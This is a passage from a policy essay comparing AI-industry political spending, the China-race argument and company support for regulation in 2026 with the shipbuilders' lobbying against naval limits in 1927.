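| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |
| Spent on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

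The results do not show which network was more effective, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Its best-known success was the defeat of Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act and ran for Congress in a Manhattan primary. He lost by 39 per cent to 35, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* (2026), although Public First had spent almost twice as much supporting him as Leading the Future had spent opposing him.

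The victory cost Leading the Future a planned gift of $25 million, which Brockman withdrew because OpenAI employees objected so strongly, NDTV Profit reports. Shearer's lawsuit had similarly embarrassed the shipbuilders, but only after they had hidden their payments for two years. Super PACs must disclose their donors, so critics could respond to Brockman during the same campaign. The disclosure is incomplete, since nonprofits linked to super PACs can often keep their donors secret.

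The networks were fighting mainly over domestic law. A central question was whether Congress should replace state AI rules with a single national system, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* (2026). Common Dreams' *Watchdog's Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered* (2026) reports that Build American AI, a nonprofit affiliated with Leading the Future, has urged Congress to override state laws.

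The same donors could oppose an AI treaty, and they would need fewer senators on their side to defeat it. AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, as Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out, so 41 senators can block it. A treaty needs two-thirds of the senators voting, so 34 opponents could block one.

### The China race as a lobbying argument

AI companies and investors have often argued that regulation would let China overtake the United States. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the argument to at least 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition could leave American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz said that California's SB 1047, a bill to require safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". The next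 year the American Edge Project, a Meta-funded advocacy group, ran television and Facebook advertisements about the AI race with China.

OpenAI's 2025 comments to the Trump administration mentioned China more than 30 times, according to Transformer. The company cited competition with China as a reason to build data centres faster, use more AI in government and loosen copyright limits on training data. Companies have also cited this competition to support opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports so that China falls behind, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world.

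Transformer argues that the story misrepresents China, whose main AI plan focuses on spreading the technology through the economy and does not mention superintelligence. The publication discloses that its main funder has close links with Anthropic. Its evidence is also consistent with a real contest, since American intelligence agencies believe that Beijing wants to lead the world in AI by 2030. People who profit from warning about a rival may also be sincere, as Shearer seems to have believed in a bigger navy before the shipbuilders paid him to promote one.

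The race argument works better against a domestic law than against a treaty. SB 1047 would have bound companies operating in California but not most Chinese developers. A treaty with China would bind both countries, so its opponents would have to argue that China would cheat or that the United States should not give up its lead.

Such lobbying can still make a treaty harder to negotiate by making each country look more hostile to the other. The opening line of the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan described a race for global dominance. A participant at a Shanghai conference told Samm Sacks that this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures.

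### The companies that asked for limits

In 1927 the three big naval shipbuilders worked against limits, whereas some of the largest AI companies have asked for them. In his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, having the industry coordinate its pace, and seeking international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also endorsed the essay.

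OpenAI and Anthropic have both supported some legislation. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, a 2025 law that makes large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. When New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, both companies expressed support and asked for a federal law. Meanwhile, OpenAI's president was a leading donor to the network that would help defeat the act's author, so companies' official positions may not fully reflect the industry's political activity.

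Critics suspect that these companies want rules that protect them from competition. A large developer can afford auditors and lawyers more easily than a new one, and a slowdown would help today's leaders stay ahead. Anthropic would lose little from restrictions on open-weight models, because it keeps its own weights private, and the chip controls it supports hold back its Chinese competitors. It also abandoned its promise to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards.

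Other evidence is more consistent with sincere concern. The California and New York laws put their main duties on large developers, so they burden Anthropic more than a small rival. Anthropic spent about $40 million supporting candidates who might regulate it. Many of its employees signed the July letter on pacing AI.

The laws these companies have supported so far mostly require disclosure, which is a small burden for a large developer, so this support is weak evidence of sincerity. Amodei's proposed speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be a better test, because it would restrict Anthropic's own research. Self-interested support can still be useful. Katō backed the naval ratio because he expected Japan to lose a race, and his support made the treaty possible. But a company that wants limits only to protect its position may stop supporting them once it expects to pull ahead.

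### How the two industries compare

The AI industry has more money for lobbying than the shipbuilders had, but it is also more divided.

| | Shipbuilders behind Shearer, 1927 | AI industry, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Business at stake | $53.7 million in navy work | About $725 billion in capital spending planned by four companies |
| Customers | The US Navy for cruisers, shipping lines for merchant ships | Hundreds of millions of people and many businesses |
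| Known political spending | About $46,750 on Shearer, and over $140,000 on a merchant shipping law | Over $117 million by the two election networks |
| Public attention | Little until the lawsuit | Intense |
| Attitude to limits | Opposed | Split |

The four companies' capital spending does not measure what a ceiling would cost them, because they could still use the data centres to run existing models. But investors paid for many of those sites in the hope of more capable models, and an American president would have to spend more to make up their losses than the navy spent to settle its shipbuilding contracts. Customers who depend on the next model might also oppose a ceiling, whereas the navy was the only customer for its cruisers.

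Public attention makes it harder for the companies to lobby against limits. UA.News reported that 52 per cent of registered voters in a CNBC survey wanted companies to pause advanced AI development until Congress passed rules. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would now fear voters on this issue more than industry money.

The split in the industry would probably help a warning agreement most. Companies that already support public safety plans and outside evaluators would have little reason to oppose a requirement to declare large training runs, as long as their Chinese competitors had to do the same. But a ceiling would threaten the growth their investors expect, and companies that now call for a slower pace might join the opposition once negotiators proposed a specific limit.
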